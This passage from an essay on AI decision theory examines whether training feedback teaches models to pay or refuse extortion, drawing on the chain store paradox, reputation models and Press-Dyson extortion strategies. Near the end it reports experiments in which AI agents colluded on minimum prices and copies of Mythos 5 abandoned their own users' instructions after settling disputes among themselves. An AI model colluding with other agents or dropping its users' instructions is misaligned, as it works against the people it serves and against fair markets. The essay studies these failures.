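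Repetition across copies gives less useful feedback than repetition within one relationship. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model to manage their accounts, and a gang tests one firm by demanding $100,000 and threatening $150,000 of damage. If the model refuses and the gang carries out its threat, that firm loses $50,000 more than it would by paying. If the gang then leaves the other 999 firms alone, they save $99.9 million between them. But each copy works for its own firm, and a grader who scores it on that firm's losses will reward paying.

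This is close to a twin prisoner's dilemma in which paying the extortionist is defecting, so standard training has the same fault. Scoring copies on their joint result would fix this, but only if the total included every firm's losses. The firms are separate customers and may not want to report their losses to the developer.

### The last threat and the unseen one

A target has no reputational reason to refuse the last demand it will ever receive, and this can weaken its reason to refuse earlier demands too. The economist Reinhard Selten described the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In his example, a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop.

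| What happens in a town | Chain earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the 20th town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would deter nobody, and the chain shares the market there as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the chain earns 40. If fighting the first two competitors deterred the next 15, and the chain shared with the last three, it would earn 81. Selten thought the backward reasoning was logically correct, but said that in the chain's place he would fight in the early towns.

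A target that knows it will receive at most 20 ransom demands is in the same position as the chain store in Selten's paradox. By the same backward induction, it pays every time, and every threatener makes a demand.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about whether a target would ever pay is enough to restore deterrence. Suppose threateners think there is a 1 per cent chance that the target is a stubborn type that always refuses. Even a target that would prefer to pay then has a reason to refuse early demands, because refusing makes it look stubborn. The $100 million demand fits their model, which requires that preventing a future demand be worth more than the extra loss from refusing one.

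Suppose also that a threatener gains as much from a payment as he loses from a refusal, so he makes a demand only if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 50 per cent. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, he stays away as long as 0.5ⁿ is below 1 per cent, where *n* is the number of possible demands left, including his own. This holds when *n* is at least 7, so the first 14 of 20 threateners leave the target alone, and the 15th is the first to make a demand.

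This result depends on threateners not knowing what type of target they face, which fits badly with the critics' claim that others can inspect AI systems. If a model refuses only to protect its reputation, someone with its weights can simulate the 20th demand, see the model pay, and then reason backwards as Selten's competitors do. A model with a fixed disposition to refuse would still deter this person.

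Inspection does less damage if there is no known last round, because backward reasoning then has nowhere to start and the calculation with *d* applies. Similarly, *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma if the players know the number of rounds, but that cooperation becomes possible if they cannot foresee when the game will end. An AI system may well know when its dealings will end, for example because its developer has announced that version's retirement date. Carrying out a threat can also end the game if it destroys the firm. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a nuclear war, which is fought only once.

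Reputation also depends on others hearing about a refusal. If a firm refuses in private, only that threatener learns from it. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an earlier model in which players hear about one another's betrayals through a social network. As the researchers gradually changed the model's parameters, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all the players to none. An AI model trained on both public and private demands could learn to refuse the public ones and pay the private ones, and its feedback would reinforce this.

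Developers can prepare for a one-time threat by removing options in advance. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a version called "disarmament", in which players take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done the same before continuing. A firm could more simply take away its agent's authority to make payments and announce this publicly. The agent's disposition would then matter less, but only for the kinds of concession the firm had thought of.

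### How repetition can teach submission

Repeated contact does not always favour the target. According to the "folk theorems" of game theory, almost any outcome can be stable between patient players, as long as nobody ends up worse off than if all the others had conspired against them. These outcomes include both cooperation on good terms and very unequal arrangements.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores. In the standard version of the repeated game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An extortioner with a factor of 3 always gains three times as much above the mutual-defection score of 1 as the opponent does. *The evolutionary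 extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that a factor of 1 gives tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

The extortioner only needs to remember the previous round. One strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
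| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner's share of cooperative rounds settles at the value *x* that satisfies

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, an average of about 3.73. This is more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

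| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The opponent's score rises the more it cooperates, so always cooperating is its best response. A model trained against this extortioner over long episodes would get prompt, plentiful and accurate feedback that pushes it towards giving in.

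People can learn the same lesson. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate strategies did better than the generous ones. Over half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

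Giving in is the best response only if the extortioner will never change. An opponent that switches from always cooperating to always defecting loses 0.91 a round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. An extortioner who adapts therefore has more to lose from a stalemate than its opponent does. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies, which can lead to fairness and cooperation by holding out. Press and Dyson observed that if the target understands what the extortioner is doing, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with little.

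The one-shot threat thus reappears as a strategy that the extortioner can choose once, after predicting how the target will adapt. A target that always adapts to raise its own score is the easiest to extort. To correct this, training would have to include extortioners who give up on targets that refuse to give in, and the model would have to hold out long enough to discover that they do.

### Correction between versions

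Developers also learn by comparing successive versions of a model. This is the critics' strongest point about threats, because those versions can provide the comparison group that a company running a single model lacks.

Suppose the users of version 7, which always pays, receive 100 demands a month. Each demand is for $10,000 and threatens $15,000 of damage, so the users lose $1 million a month. Version 8 always refuses. In its first month the extortionists have not yet noticed the change, and users lose $1.5 million. Demands then fall to 20 a month, and the monthly loss falls to $300,000. After six months, version 8 has cost its users $3 million, while version 7 would have cost them $6 million. A developer who judged the new version after one month would probably go back to the old one.

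The comparison works only if the developer counts total losses. Records of individual demands would still be misleading, even if they covered the whole fleet. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent can apply EDT after simply observing how similar agents fared in the same situation. CDT calls for something like a randomised trial, in which the predictor cannot foresee which act the experimenter will assign. But both theories take what the agent has observed as given, so they compare paying with refusing after the demand has arrived.

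The comparison also needs enough threats. If chance alone caused the month-to-month variation, a fall from 100 demands to 20 would be about seven times its standard error, and so very unlikely to be a fluke. A fall from five to one would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. The gravest threats may be too rare to compare at all. If a threat that could destroy a firm arises once every five years across all users, and each version stays in use for six months, about nine versions in ten will be replaced before such a threat arises.

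Problems between copies are easier to correct when customers can see the damage. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two agents that each provide part of a service, whose overall quality is that of the weaker part. Each agent's reward is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, which the two split if they tie. If both choose a quality of 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is a quality of 0, where each gets 2, and typical learning algorithms end up there. A company would notice that the service had stopped working and could change the rewards before the next version.

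Anthropic's results on conflicting instructions are consistent with this kind of improvement, since the older models settled far fewer disputes than Mythos 5. But Anthropic does not expect the problems it found to disappear on their own, and argues that neither greater intelligence nor aligning each agent individually automatically improves coordination. Human institutions such as reputation and courts punish people who abuse trust, but agents enter the market with no comparable institutions.

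### What companies have reason to teach

A participant in the discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked whether anyone outside the AI companies needs to work on this problem. Companies have strong commercial incentives to make their systems coordinate, because coordination could prevent conflicts between copies and be sold as a service.

Others disagreed over whether these incentives would produce only son-of-CDT or a broader sympathy for theories that recommend cooperating with copies. One suggested teaching the model to consider each choice from its developer's perspective.

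The participant who predicted son-of-CDT is probably right about what companies will reward, but that does not determine what a model will learn from the rewards. Training Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas also changed its views about predictors, so the opposite kind of training could have wider effects too, though nobody in the discussion presented an experiment showing that it does.

A model that considers its developer's perspective would respond well to extortion. A developer that wants to protect 1,000 client firms has reason to prefer a model that refuses, even if the firm that receives the first demand would rather pay. But one participant thought current models increasingly consider which answer their developer would score highly instead. If the grader scores only the losses after a demand has arrived, that answer is to pay.

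Companies will not want their agents to coordinate in every situation. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market, gave them identical costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that could not communicate directly still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. In several of the conflicts over programming languages, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to choose the language by a contest, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. A company that trains its agents to get along may also have to train them not to collude on prices or drop their users' instructions.

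Commercial incentives for cooperation are also weaker between companies. If one firm's agent cooperates with a rival firm's agent, the rival gets part of the benefit, and neither developer can retrain the other's model.

### How much of the argument survives

Small threats will be common when the people making them return or talk to one another. The losses will be visible, and a developer who compares total losses can correct a disposition to pay. The developer still has to avoid scoring each demand separately, because doing so across thousands of demands would favour paying.

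The argument mostly holds for threats that are very large, secret or final. These provide little or no feedback before the decisive case, and reputation gives a model no reason to refuse them. Practice on small threats may still help, depending on what the model learned from it. A model that refuses out of habit may refuse the last threat too, but one that learned to refuse because others are watching and will return can correctly recognize when this is no longer true, and give in.

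The claim about sparse feedback mostly fails for predictors and copies, but standard training can push a model towards two-boxing and defection however many cases it sees, and more cases speed this up. Developers will notice if this leads copies to sabotage each other's work, and they can then change the rewards. They may not notice that a model has learned to two-box if its performance on the main task keeps improving.

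Repetition does not affect the argument about acausal dealings. A billion copies could each make a choice about distant agents every day without ever observing what those agents did.
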